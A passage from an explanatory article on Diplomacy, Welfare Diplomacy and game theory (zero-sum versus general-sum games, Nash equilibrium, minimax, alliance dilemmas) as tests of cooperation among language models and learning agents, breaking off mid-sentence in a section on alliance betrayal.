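# Zero-sum and general-sum negotiation games as tests of cooperation in language models

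## How Diplomacy is played, and what makes a game zero-sum or general-sum

Researchers use negotiation games, in which players talk and make deals before they act, to test how well large language models cooperate with each other and with people. The best known is Diplomacy, a board game that Allan B. Calhamer published in 1959. Its seven players spend much of their time forming alliances, but only one can win outright. The game is zero-sum because what one player gains, the others lose. In a general-sum game, the players can all do well or all do badly, depending on how they play. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) turned Diplomacy into a general-sum game by changing how players score.

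### The rules of Diplomacy

Each player controls one of seven European powers on the eve of the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 provinces that are supply centres, each of which supports one military unit, either an army or a fleet. All units are equally strong. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three, which leaves 12 neutral centres for the players to take in the opening years. Players draw their powers at random, but nothing after that depends on luck.

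A game year has two turns of movement, Spring and Fall, and each begins with negotiation. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) allows half an hour before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. Players may say whatever they like, and they usually talk privately in groups of two or three. Then everyone secretly writes one order for each of their units, and all the players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit. A fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water.

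In Winter, after the Fall turn, each player counts the centres they control. A player gains control of a centre by having a unit there at the end of a Fall turn, and keeps it until another power does the same. A player with more centres than units may build new units in vacant home centres, and a player with more units than centres must remove the surplus. Conquest therefore makes further conquest easier, since each captured centre lets its new owner support one more unit and any previous owner one fewer.

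The first player to control 18 centres, a bare majority, wins, but many games end before anyone does. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), players can agree to stop early, and everyone who still has pieces on the board shares the draw equally, however uneven their positions. The 2023 edition keeps the shared draw and adds games that end after a set number of turns or hours, with the win going to the player who has the most centres.

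Players call the game "full-press" when they can exchange private messages before moving, and "no-press" when they cannot communicate at all. The rules of movement are the same in both.

### Why a player needs help, and why a promise of help is only a promise

All units are equally strong, so one unit alone cannot push another out of a province. Suppose a German army holds Burgundy and a French army attacks it from Marseilles. The attack fails because it is one against one. If a second army, in neighbouring Gascony, gives up its own move to support the attack, the attack succeeds two against one, and the German army must retreat or disband.

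If both attacking armies are French, France can do this alone. If the army in Gascony is English and France has no other unit in reach, France needs England's support. The French player asks for it, and the English player agrees. Both then write their orders in secret. England can order the support, leave its army idle, or even support the German defenders, and the French player finds out only when everyone's orders are revealed and it is too late to change them.

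The rules do not punish the English player for this. Renegade Game Studios notes that discussions and even written agreements "do not bind a player". In its example, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders that army to hold, so two German units whose moves depended on the vacancy stay where they are.

The sample game in the same rulebook shows how much an ally's help can matter when two players cooperate against a third. In Spring 1902 Turkey attacks a Russian fleet in Rumania with a strength of two and fails, because two Russian armies support the fleet and bring the defence to three. In the Fall Turkey attacks again with Austria's help. One Austrian army supports the attack, and another attacks a Russian army in Galicia that is supporting the fleet, which under the rules normally cancels that support. Turkey takes Rumania, and the Russian fleet is removed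 from the board because it has nowhere to retreat. Without Austria's help, Turkey's attack would have met a defence of equal strength and failed again.

Players may keep their word because the game goes on. England and France will still be neighbours next turn, and a player with a reputation for lying will struggle to find help. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) also observe in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* that, because the talks are private and non-binding, building trust over many turns can decide how well a player does.

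### Payoffs, equilibrium and efficiency

A few terms from game theory make it possible to say exactly what is going on here. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. A *strategy* is a complete plan of play: it fixes what the player will do in every situation that could arise, given everything that has happened so far. (Researchers who train AI systems often say "policy" instead.)

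The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
| **A defects** | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting either way. The same reasoning holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

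The outcome in which both defect is a *Nash equilibrium*: a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In symbols, write s_i for player i's strategy, s_−i for the strategies of everyone else, and u_i for player i's payoff. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy t_i,

u_i(s_i, s_−i) ≥ u_i(t_i, s_−i).

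Only mutual defection passes this test, since a player who switches alone to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Under mutual cooperation, a player who switches alone to defection rises from 3 to 5. In the other two cells, the cooperating player can switch to defection and get 1 instead of 0.

An outcome is *Pareto-dominated* when some other outcome is worse for no player and better for at least one. Mutual defection is Pareto-dominated because both players prefer (3, 3) to (1, 1). An outcome that no other outcome dominates is *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no player can do better unless another does worse. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-efficient in this game, but so are (5, 0) and (0, 5), which shows that an efficient outcome need not be fair.

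The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, which is also its only inefficient outcome. Letting the players talk first does not help by itself, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs. A player who cares only about those payoffs and will never meet the other again still does better by breaking the promise. England's promise over Burgundy is weak for much the same reason, though England also has later turns to consider.

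Nash equilibrium is a limited guide to Diplomacy. The definition considers one player changing strategy while the others keep theirs, but allies in Diplomacy change strategy together. The concept is also little help in working out what players will do when they cannot predict one another's strategies. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge both problems and use it anyway, largely for simplicity.

### Zero-sum, purely cooperative and general-sum games

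In a *zero-sum* game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever happens. The total need not be zero, so some writers prefer the term "constant-sum". If seven players always share one point, subtracting a seventh of a point from each player's payoff makes the total zero without changing which outcomes each player prefers.

Is Diplomacy zero-sum? Strictly, that depends on how we score it, since the basic rules provide for winners and draws but attach no numbers to them. The usual conventions do make it zero-sum. Mukobi and colleagues describe two that the online platform webDiplomacy uses, and both divide a fixed pot of points. A player who reaches 18 centres takes the whole pot under either system. They differ over draws:

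- Under draw-size scoring, the survivors split the pot equally, so each player in a three-way draw gets a third.
- Under sum-of-squares scoring, each survivor's share is proportional to the square of their number of centres. If three survivors hold 16, 12 and 6 centres, the squares are 256, 144 and 36, and the shares come to about 59, 33 and 8 per cent.

The players' bets at the start of a game fix the size of the pot. What happens on the board changes only the division.

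*Purely cooperative* games are at the other extreme. Every player receives the same payoff, so nobody's interests conflict. One example is Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other hints and earn a single score as a team. Hanabi is hard because players must communicate and coordinate well, but they have no reason to mislead each other.

In a *general-sum* game, the players' total payoff depends on what they do. The prisoner's dilemma is general-sum because its four outcomes have totals of 6, 5, 5 and 2. Taken literally, this definition also covers Hanabi, where a good team scores more than a bad one. Unlike Hanabi, the prisoner's dilemma is *mixed-motive*, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both players want to avoid (1, 1), but each would like to exploit the other. Welfare Diplomacy is also general-sum and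 mixed-motive, because all seven players can score well in the same game but still have reasons to attack one another.

### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and produces text. It has no view of the board and no memory of the game between requests. To make it play, researchers write a program, often called a harness or scaffold, that turns the state of the game into a prompt, sends it to the model and converts the reply into moves. A separate program, the game engine, applies the rules.

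The prompts that Mukobi and colleagues used have two parts. One explains that the model is an expert player in charge of, say, Germany, sets out the special rules of the variant and specifies the format of the reply. The other describes the current position:

- the messages that the player has sent and received this turn, with summaries of those from earlier turns
- the orders that every power gave on the last three turns
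- who owns which centres, where all the units stand and which provinces each unit can reach
- the types of order that are legal in this phase, with the units that the player commands

The model's reply also has a fixed structure. The model first writes its private reasoning about the situation, which the other players never see. It then gives the orders it intends to submit and the messages it wants to send, with each message addressed to one power or to everyone. The program delivers the messages and asks all the players for a new reply. With three rounds of messages per turn, a model can revise its orders twice in response to the messages it receives, and only the orders from the last round count. In a no-press game, the model sends no messages and gives only its reasoning and orders.

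Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness along similar lines for ordinary models with no special training in the game. Earlier work, they note, had relied either on such training or on the most advanced models then available. Their harness does more of the map-reading for the model, listing for each unit the nearest rival units and the nearest centres still to capture, with the shortest path to each. It also gives the model a private diary and a label for its relationship with every other power, from enemy to ally. Because models make mistakes, the prompt lists every legal move. If a reply is late, garbled or illegal, the harness asks again. If that fails, it orders the unit to hold or sends no message.

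The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders in the benchmark games. When an ally's promised support never arrives, the ally may have lied or may have written an invalid order. The position on the board looks the same in both cases, so a researcher who wants to count betrayals has to check the messages, the private reasoning and the rejected orders.

In game theory, the payoffs describe what a player actually wants. A prompted model is told about the payoffs in a few sentences that say what to aim for, so researchers have to test whether it plays as if it wanted them.

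### Why researchers care

Researchers study how AI plays board games because AI systems may come to act for many different people and organisations, whose interests will sometimes clash. Mukobi and colleagues expect language models to take on such roles more and more, and they place their work in *cooperative AI*, a field that studies how to make these interactions turn out well for everyone involved. This requires measuring *cooperative capabilities*, by which they mean the skills that help an agent reach goals it shares with others. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency has funded research on AI Diplomacy with real diplomatic work in mind.

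In 2023, Mukobi and colleagues surveyed the available multi-agent tests and found that most were either zero-sum or purely cooperative. The purely cooperative ones include Hanabi and Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. These games reward coordination, but players never have to bargain with someone who wants something different or make a commitment that the other side has reason to doubt. Diplomacy players must do both constantly, but they are competing for a fixed prize. Exceptions included Melting Pot, a collection of simple simulated worlds that has mixed-motive situations but leaves little room for communication or long-term planning. Mukobi and colleagues wanted a test with the negotiation of Diplomacy in which all the players could come out ahead.

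## Why a zero-sum game has no outcome that is better for everyone

The players of a zero-sum game can never all gain by cooperating, because their payoffs always add up to the same total. This is why Mukobi and colleagues wanted a different game for testing cooperation.

### The argument from a fixed total

Write u_i(x) for player i's payoff in outcome x, and c for the fixed total in a zero-sum game with n players. Every outcome x then satisfies

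u_1(x) + u_2(x) + … + u_n(x) = c.

Suppose an outcome y Pareto-dominates x. Then nobody gets less in y than in x, and at least one player gets more, so the total must be higher in y. But both outcomes total c, so no outcome can dominate another, and every outcome is Pareto-efficient. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this a well-known corollary of the definition. The result also holds for gambles, because an average of outcomes that each total c also totals c.

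In a zero-sum game, therefore, no Nash equilibrium can be better for everyone than another. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. No such change is possible when seven Diplomacy players compete for a fixed total score, because any outcome that is better for one player, such as Austria, is worse for at least one other.

This makes cooperation hard to measure. The total payoff is fixed, so seven players who betray each other every turn average a seventh of the pot, the same as seven who keep every promise. Some other measures of welfare do vary, such as the product of the players' payoffs, which is highest when they share the pot equally. But a higher product would only mean that the same pot was divided more evenly.

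Mukobi and colleagues add that the seven players as a group have no *bargaining problem*. In a bargaining problem, people disagree about which of several good agreements to choose, and they may all end up worse off if they settle on none. When every outcome is efficient, a failure to agree can't hurt everyone. Standard Diplomacy therefore offers no opportunity for *global cooperation*, cooperation that benefits all the players.

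The statement that a zero-sum game has poor cooperative equilibria could mean that every equilibrium gives the group the same total payoff. In a game with at least three players, it could also mean that an equilibrium is poor for some players, who could have done better together at the expense of the rest. It cannot mean that all the players could have done better, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why two players have nothing to agree on

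Rosen's *Diplomacy and Game Theory* gives an example of a two-player conflict inside Diplomacy. On the first turn, Italy moves an army into Piedmont, next to the French home centre of Marseilles. France has just moved its own army from Marseilles to Spain, a neutral centre that it hopes to capture. France must decide whether to send the army back or leave it in Spain, and Italy whether to attack Marseilles or stay put. Rosen assigns illustrative payoffs to France, and Italy's are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

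| France's payoff | Italy attacks Marseilles | Italy stays put |
|---|---|---|
| **France returns to Marseilles** | 0 | −2 |
| **France stays in Spain** | −5 | 0 |

If Italy knew that France would return, Italy would stay put and France would lose 2. France does better by being unpredictable. If it returns with probability p, its average payoff is −5(1 − p) when Italy attacks and −2p when Italy stays put. These are equal when p = 5/7, which gives France an average of −10/7, or about −1.43, whatever Italy does. Italy can also protect itself by randomising. If it attacks with probability 2/7, France averages −10/7 whatever France does.

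By the *minimax theorem*, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a number like this, called its value. Let A be the table of the first player's payoffs, and let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players choose their moves. Then

max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = V.

The left-hand side is the most that the first player can guarantee, and the middle expression is the lowest average the second player can hold them to. In any equilibrium the first player must get exactly V. If they got less, they would switch to the strategy that guarantees V, and if they got more, the second player would switch to the strategy that holds them to V. All equilibria are therefore worth the same to each player, so the two have no better one to agree on. In principle the theorem also covers a full two-player game of Diplomacy, such as the France-against-Austria version in *No-Press Diplomacy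 from Scratch* (2021), which keeps the usual map and the 18-centre target.

Repeating the game doesn't help. Suppose France and Italy play the Marseilles game 100 times. France can randomise the same way each time and average −10/7 regardless of what has happened before, so Italy cannot threaten it with anything worse. Italy could offer France something better, but that would come out of Italy's own payoff, and Italy can already hold France to −10/7 without a deal. French threats and promises fail for the same reasons. The value of the repeated game is therefore 100 times that of a single game.

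Talking doesn't help either, because if France believed what Italy said, Italy would have a reason to do the opposite. If Italy said it would stay put and France believed it, France would leave its army in Spain, and Italy would do best to attack. If Italy announced an attack and France believed it, France would bring its army back, and Italy would do best to stay put.

France can avoid the problem by ignoring Italy and randomising. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) makes the general point that the receiver of a message can always secure the payoff they would have had without it, by choosing the action that was best beforehand. In a zero-sum game, the sender can gain from a message only if the receiver loses, so a rational receiver ignores any message that would benefit the sender.

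This problem also arises outside zero-sum games. According to *Issues in Communication Game*, free messages can carry information only if the response the sender wants depends on what the sender knows. In the model of *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), good and bad senders alike want the receiver to cooperate, so the receiver learns nothing from their messages, and more rounds of talk do not change this. All these results assume that the receiver reasons well, so a player may still gain by lying to a credulous opponent.

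### How threats can support cooperation in other games

Repetition matters a great deal when both players can gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and both players cooperate until one defects, after which both defect forever.

A player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects now gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

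3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

If another round is at least as likely as not, the threat of future defection is enough to keep both players cooperating.

The *folk theorem* generalises this. In a repeated game with no known end, if the players care enough about the future, any achievable set of average payoffs can arise in a Nash equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than that player could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can secure 1 by always defecting, so an average of 3 each qualifies. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will cooperate.

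The theorem also implies that no outcome of a two-player zero-sum game gives both players more than they can each guarantee themselves. One player can guarantee V and the other −V, and these add up to zero, which is the total payoff in every outcome.

Seven players have more to negotiate over. Six opponents acting together could presumably eliminate the seventh, so no player can secure much alone and nearly the whole pot is open to negotiation. How it is divided can then depend on threats and promises. Rosen points out that zero-sum games with many players can have several equilibria that are worth different amounts to each player, and that players may not know which to aim for. None of these equilibria is better for everyone than another, but some players may have good reason to form an alliance.

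Threats of retaliation are weaker when players know which round is last. If two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the tenth round. Both will defect in that round whatever happens in the ninth, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay on international relations, describes a version in which each player loses 15 over three rounds of mutual defection but only 3 over three rounds of mutual cooperation. Rational players who know that there are three rounds will still defect in all of them.

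According to the essay, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma if one side can eliminate the other. This matters in Diplomacy, where a successful betrayal may leave nobody to retaliate.

Players can sometimes sustain cooperation even when they know which round is the last. If a single round has several equilibria, they can agree to punish a defector by playing one that the defector dislikes. Mukobi and colleagues find that threats can support cooperation in a simplified, fixed-length version of Welfare Diplomacy, except when the others have too little time left to retaliate.

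### Is Diplomacy really zero-sum?

The argument requires payoffs with a fixed total, so it depends on the scoring rule. Draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring both qualify because they divide a fixed pot. Under sum-of-squares scoring, three survivors with 14, 12 and 8 centres get about 0.49, 0.36 and 0.16 of the pot, which add up to 1 before rounding. If the largest power then takes a centre from the smallest, the shares become about 0.54, 0.34 and 0.12, so the middle power's share falls even though it keeps all 12 of its centres.

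Researchers often use sum-of-squares scoring to score AI players. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, entered a program in 116 games against people on webDiplomacy, and it averaged 26.6 per cent of the pot. An average player gets a seventh, or 14.3 per cent. Since the pot is fixed, the program's six opponents must have averaged about 12.2 per cent. *DipLLM* (2025) uses the same scoring for a language model with extra training in Diplomacy, so the average score in its games is also fixed at a seventh of the pot.

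In some scoring systems, the total number of points can vary. Under the *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System*, a player who wins outright gets 75 points and every other player gets 0.1 points for each year they lasted. If the win comes two years later, the winner still gets 75 points but each survivor gets 0.2 more. The later win therefore Pareto-dominates the earlier one, though the gain is small.

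The difference is larger in Diplomacy World's *Proposed DipCon Scoring System*. Each player in a three-way draw starts with 33⅓ points and loses one for every centre they hold beyond the smallest survivor's count. Players with 14, 12 and 8 centres would score 27⅓, 29⅓ and 33⅓. If they redistributed the centres to hold 12, 11 and 11, they would score 32⅓, 33⅓ and 33⅓, so the first two would gain and the third would score the same.

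Even when the points have a fixed total, players may care about other things. In *Objectives Other Than Winning* (1974), Calhamer, the game's inventor, described a long-running argument about this. "Win Only" players thought that a player who couldn't win should aim for a draw, while "Strong Second" players also gave credit for finishing second behind a winner. Calhamer recalled a postal game in which three players held 17, 11 and 6 centres. The player with 11 could have secured second place by giving the leader a centre, which would have ended the game at 18, 10 and 6. But that player valued only wins and draws, so joined forces with the weakest player and held out for a three-way draw.

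If the second player had valued second place, the leader could have offered it protection in exchange for help. Calhamer observes that a leader loses nothing by helping others towards such goals, because they don't interfere with winning. A win that leaves the second player alive is then better for that player than a win that destroys it, and no worse for the winner, even though the second player scores zero points either way.

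Rosen says Diplomacy is zero-sum if players accept the official aim of winning. But he ranks survival above elimination in his list of standard preferences, and with that ranking the players' payoffs no longer add up to a fixed total. He also mentions players who would rather finish a long alliance with a draw than take a certain win.

Attitudes to risk have a similar effect. Suppose the last two players are equally strong and can either split the pot in a draw or fight for all of it with even chances. Either way, each gets half the pot on average. But if a player's satisfaction grows with the square root of their share, the draw is worth about 0.71 to them and the fight only 0.5. Both prefer the draw, so it Pareto-dominates the fight in terms of satisfaction. In the forum discussion *Moderate scoring systems*, JECE (2022) complains that players settle for draws too early under winner-take-all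 scoring because they have so much to lose. This is one player's impression, but it matches the behaviour we would expect from risk-averse players.

Caution can benefit every player only if games can end in draws. If every game had a single winner and players cared only about winning, each player's payoff would be their probability of winning. Those probabilities would add up to 1 however cautious the players were.

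The objection is right about people, and it means that Diplomacy players can sometimes find small gains for everyone. The main contest is unchanged, because at most one player can win it. The argument holds exactly for a program trained to maximise its share of a fixed pot of points, but for a person or a prompted language model it holds only as far as the player wants those points.

### How wanting to beat others can make any game zero-sum

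Motives can also work in the other direction and turn a general-sum game into a zero-sum one. Suppose each of n players wants to do better than the others, and so values an outcome at

v_i = u_i − (the average payoff of the other n − 1 players).

These values always add up to zero. Each player's payoff counts once in that player's favour, and it counts against each of the n − 1 others with a weight of 1/(n − 1), so the gains and losses cancel. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, this gives:

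| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | (0, 0) | (−5, 5) |
| **A defects** | (5, −5) | (0, 0) |

If the players in a prisoner's dilemma care only about finishing ahead, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally good, because the players finish level in both. Defection is still the better choice whatever the other player does, and repeating the game no longer gives them a reason to cooperate. A language model told to maximise its own score may instead try to finish ahead of everyone else. If all the players do this, a researcher can learn about their aims from their failure to cooperate, but perhaps nothing about their skill.

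A milder desire to come out ahead makes cooperation harder but not impossible. Suppose each player subtracts only a fraction k of the other's payoff from their own. The threat of permanent defection then supports cooperation if δ is at least (2 + 3k)/(4 + k). This threshold is 0.5 when k is 0 and about 0.78 when k is 0.5. It reaches 1 when k is 1, so the threat fails if there is any chance that the game will end.

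Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how much states think in zero-sum terms. Realists hold that states worry about how much they gain compared with others, called *relative gains*, and that this often prevents cooperation. Liberal institutionalists are more hopeful about cooperation because they think states care mainly about their own *absolute gains*.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that both sides had wrongly traced their disagreement to what states want. He uses a simple model to link the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face. The game Diplomacy may illustrate this link. A player who cares only about surviving still has to watch a neighbour's gains, because each new centre supports another unit that could attack. The player would have less reason to mind those gains if the neighbour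 could not use them to attack.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but argues that they matter much less when there are more competitors. The formula above shows one way this can happen. Suppose two of seven players face the prisoner's dilemma while the other five get nothing. Mutual cooperation is now worth 3 − 3/6 = 2.5 to each of the two, and mutual defection is worth 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Each partner's gain has only a sixth of its former weight, so the two again have a reason to cooperate. Their cooperation leaves the five bystanders worse off, since each values the outcome at −1 if the pair cooperates and at about −0.33 if both defect. The total is still zero, so adding players allows two of them to benefit from cooperating, but not all seven.

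Other scholars dispute how far Snidal's result reaches. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Mosher (2003) argues in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that Snidal's claim about the number of states depends on two inaccurate assumptions. The calculation for seven players does depend on one strong assumption, that each player compares itself with the average of all the others. A state that compares itself only with its main rival is in the two-player case whenever it deals with that rival, however many other states there are.

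## Alliances within zero-sum games with many players

When a zero-sum game has three or more players, two of them can both gain at the expense of a third. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern treat this as the essential feature of the three-player game, in which any two players who combine can secure an advantage over the one left out.

They also found a way to turn any general-sum game into a zero-sum one. It adds a passive player, who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the total of everyone else's. With such a player, the prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

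| | A's payoff | B's payoff | Passive player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| **Only A defects** | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| **Only B defects** | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Each row adds up to zero, so no outcome is better than another for all three players. But A and B face the same dilemma as before. The only change is that their cooperation now harms the passive player, who loses 6 when they cooperate and 2 when they don't.

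The fixed total in a zero-sum game rules out cooperation among all the players, but not within a smaller group. Any problem of cooperation that arises in a general-sum game can therefore also arise among some of the players in a zero-sum game.

The device works only if the added player is passive. Take two players who each get ½ if both choose option 1 and each lose 1 otherwise. The third player loses 1 in the first case and gets 2 in the second. If the third player could make payments, they might offer one of the others 2 to choose differently. The bribed player would get 1 instead of ½, and the third player would get 0 instead of −1. Players left out of an alliance in Diplomacy have no points to hand over, but they can similarly offer military support, a supply centre or a better alliance.

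### Why allies may desert

Suppose any two of three players can combine to take 1 from the third and share it. If A and B combine and split the gain equally, the payoffs to A, B and C are ½, ½ and −1. C can then offer B 0.7 to change sides, keeping 0.3 for itself. B and C both do better than before, and A is left with −1. But then A can offer C an equal split, which C prefers to 0.3, and B ends up with −1.

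No division of the payoffs is safe from offers like these. A safe division would have to give every pair at least the 1 that they could get by combining, so the payoffs of the three pairs would have to add up to at least 3. But each player belongs to two pairs, so that sum is twice the total payoff, which is zero. Game theorists call the set of safe divisions the *core*. The core is empty in this game, and Forgó (2004) explains in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* that this can happen in constant-sum games.

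Von Neumann and Morgenstern concluded that theory could not be expected to predict which alliance will form. It could be used only to determine how allies must divide their gains to stop either from deserting. In this game they must split them equally, whichever two players combine. B's experience suggests that such an alliance might last, even though a better offer is always possible, because a player who deserts may set off further deals and end up with less than before.

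This theory assumes that allies keep their agreements. Forgó defines cooperative games as those in which the rules let players make binding agreements. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) instead assumes that each player acts independently and that there are no coalitions. Diplomacy has elements of both, because players constantly form coalitions but each writes their orders alone. Allies must therefore decide whether to trust each other as well as how to divide what they gain.

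### The alliance dilemma

Hughes and colleagues describe this problem of trust using the four payoffs of a two-player game. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a *social dilemma* if it meets three conditions:

- R > P, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation is better than cooperating with a defector.
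- Either T > R, which gives a player a reason to defect out of greed, or P > S, which gives a reason to defect out of fear. Both may hold.

The dilemma is *strict* if 2R > T + S also holds, which means that the players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. The prisoner's dilemma in the table above meets every condition, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1.

An *alliance dilemma* is a social dilemma between two players inside a larger zero-sum game, given what the others do. If the strategies of everyone except players i and j are held constant, what remains is a two-player game between i and j. Their total payoff can vary in this smaller game because the other players' payoffs offset the change.

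To find out how often this happens, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random games in which three players each choose 0 or 1 and share one point. If all three choose the same number, each gets a third. A player who alone chooses 1 gets p, a player who alone chooses 0 gets q, and the other two split the rest. The values of p and q vary between games. For each game, they tried 11 strategies for a "stubborn" third player, from always choosing 0 to always choosing 1, and checked whether any strategy left the other two in a social dilemma.

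At least one alliance dilemma arose in 54 per cent of the games, and dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player was more predictable. Hughes and colleagues report that 12 per cent of the games with dilemmas had strict ones, but the payoffs suggest that this is a percentage of all 1,000 games. If p and q are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, there is a dilemma when both are above a third (4/9 of games) or both are below a third (1/9), and it is strict only when both are below. About 56 per cent of games would then have a dilemma, and 11 per cent a strict one. We can't infer from such small, symmetrical games how often alliance dilemmas occur in Diplomacy, but dilemmas can arise in zero-sum games that weren't designed to produce them.

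### Why learning agents fail to form alliances

Hughes and colleagues studied two of these games closely. In Matching, a player who chooses differently from the other two gets nothing, and the other two get half a point each. In Odd One Out, that player gets the whole point.

Suppose the stubborn player always chooses 0. In Matching, the other two should both choose 1, which leaves the stubborn player with nothing. In Odd One Out, they cooperate by choosing 0, since the stubborn player wins everything if both choose 1. The payoffs to the two potential allies are:

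| | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Fear |
| **Odd One Out** | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Greed |

The agents in these experiments learn by gradient ascent. Each one repeatedly adjusts its probability of cooperating, in whichever direction raises its own average payoff given what the other is doing at the time. Let x be A's probability of cooperating and y be B's. In Matching, A's average payoff is

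y/2 + (1 − x)(1 − y)/3.

As x rises, A's expected payoff changes at the rate −(1 − y)/3, which is negative unless B is certain to cooperate. A therefore learns to cooperate less, and so does B. Both end up copying the stubborn player and get 1/3 each, although they could have had 1/2 each by cooperating.

In Odd One Out, A's average payoff is y(1 − 2x/3), which changes at the rate −2y/3 as x rises. Each agent again learns to cooperate less, and they tend towards never cooperating, which gives them 0. They would average 3/8 each if both cooperated three-quarters of the time, choosing independently. Small differences in where the agents start or how fast they learn can lead to very different results, because if A stops cooperating first, the corresponding rate for B falls to zero, so B stops adjusting and A can go on exploiting B's remaining cooperation.

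Two allies who took turns winning Odd One Out would do better still, averaging 1/2 each. But they would need to agree on whose turn it was, and these agents cannot make agreements. Each treats the other's behaviour as given, so A has no way to learn that its own cooperation might lead B to cooperate.

A longer game called Gifting gave a similar result. Three players start with five chips each, and on each turn a player gives one of their chips to another player or discards it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins one point, and players who tie for first share it. If everyone always discards, all three tie and get 1/3 each. Two players who swap chips can get 1/2 each, but a player who receives a chip and gives nothing back can win outright.

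Agents that learned independently soon settled into discarding all their chips, which led to a three-way draw. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one of them with a program that copied the first agent's moves. The first agent learned to give chips to the copier, and the two shared the point. This showed that the agent could learn to cooperate if its partner reliably reciprocated, which the independent learners never did.

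### What contracts change

Hughes and colleagues next let the agents sign contracts. On each turn an agent could name a partner, an action for the partner to take and an action it promised to take itself. If two agents made matching offers, the game forced both to carry them out. An ally could no longer accept a chip and give nothing back, which ruled out the payoffs S and T, leaving only R and P.

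When two agents could sign contracts and the third could not, the two consistently shared the point. When all three could sign, they competed for partners and gave more gifts, and players who signed more contracts tended to collect more chips. The researchers liken the exchange of chips to economic output, though they warn against reading much into such a simple model. The players' total payoff was still one point, no matter how many chips they exchanged.

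In another version, the game did not force agents to keep their contracts. An agent that failed to deliver within six turns lost a point, as much as it could gain by winning. This version was harder to learn because untrained agents act at random and break their contracts, so they learn from the penalties never to sign any. To prevent this, the researchers made agents propose randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents at first signed contracts to give each other nothing, and later learned that contracts to exchange gifts brought higher rewards. They still gave fewer gifts than agents with unbreakable contracts, probably because some partners continued to break theirs.

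These experiments used small neural networks that had no initial knowledge of promises or reputation. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about both, so it may not fail in the same way. But the dilemma comes from the payoffs, so a model that pursues them will have the same incentive to defect.

### How alliances form and end in Diplomacy

Diplomacy players can't make enforceable contracts, but an alliance can still be worth a lot to them early in the game. Suppose England and France each have three units and both want to attack Germany. If they distrust each other, each may keep one unit at home as a guard, which leaves four for the attack. If they trust each other, they can send all six. This could create an alliance dilemma, because both do better if neither keeps a guard, but whoever leaves a border open risks losing home centres to the other.

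The 12 neutral centres and the weaker neighbours give early allies plenty to share. Betrayal is also risky at this stage because several other powers could help the victim or exploit the fighting. As the allies succeed, they have fewer enemies to attack together, and fewer outsiders could punish a traitor. Each ally also gets closer to 18 centres, which they cannot both reach because there are only 34. If games always continued until somebody won, every alliance would have to end in betrayal or in one ally letting the other win.

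A shared draw gives the allies another way to finish. Under draw-size scoring, two survivors get half the pot each. Suppose one of them is considering a betrayal that would win the whole pot with probability w and otherwise leave the traitor with a share d. The betrayal pays if
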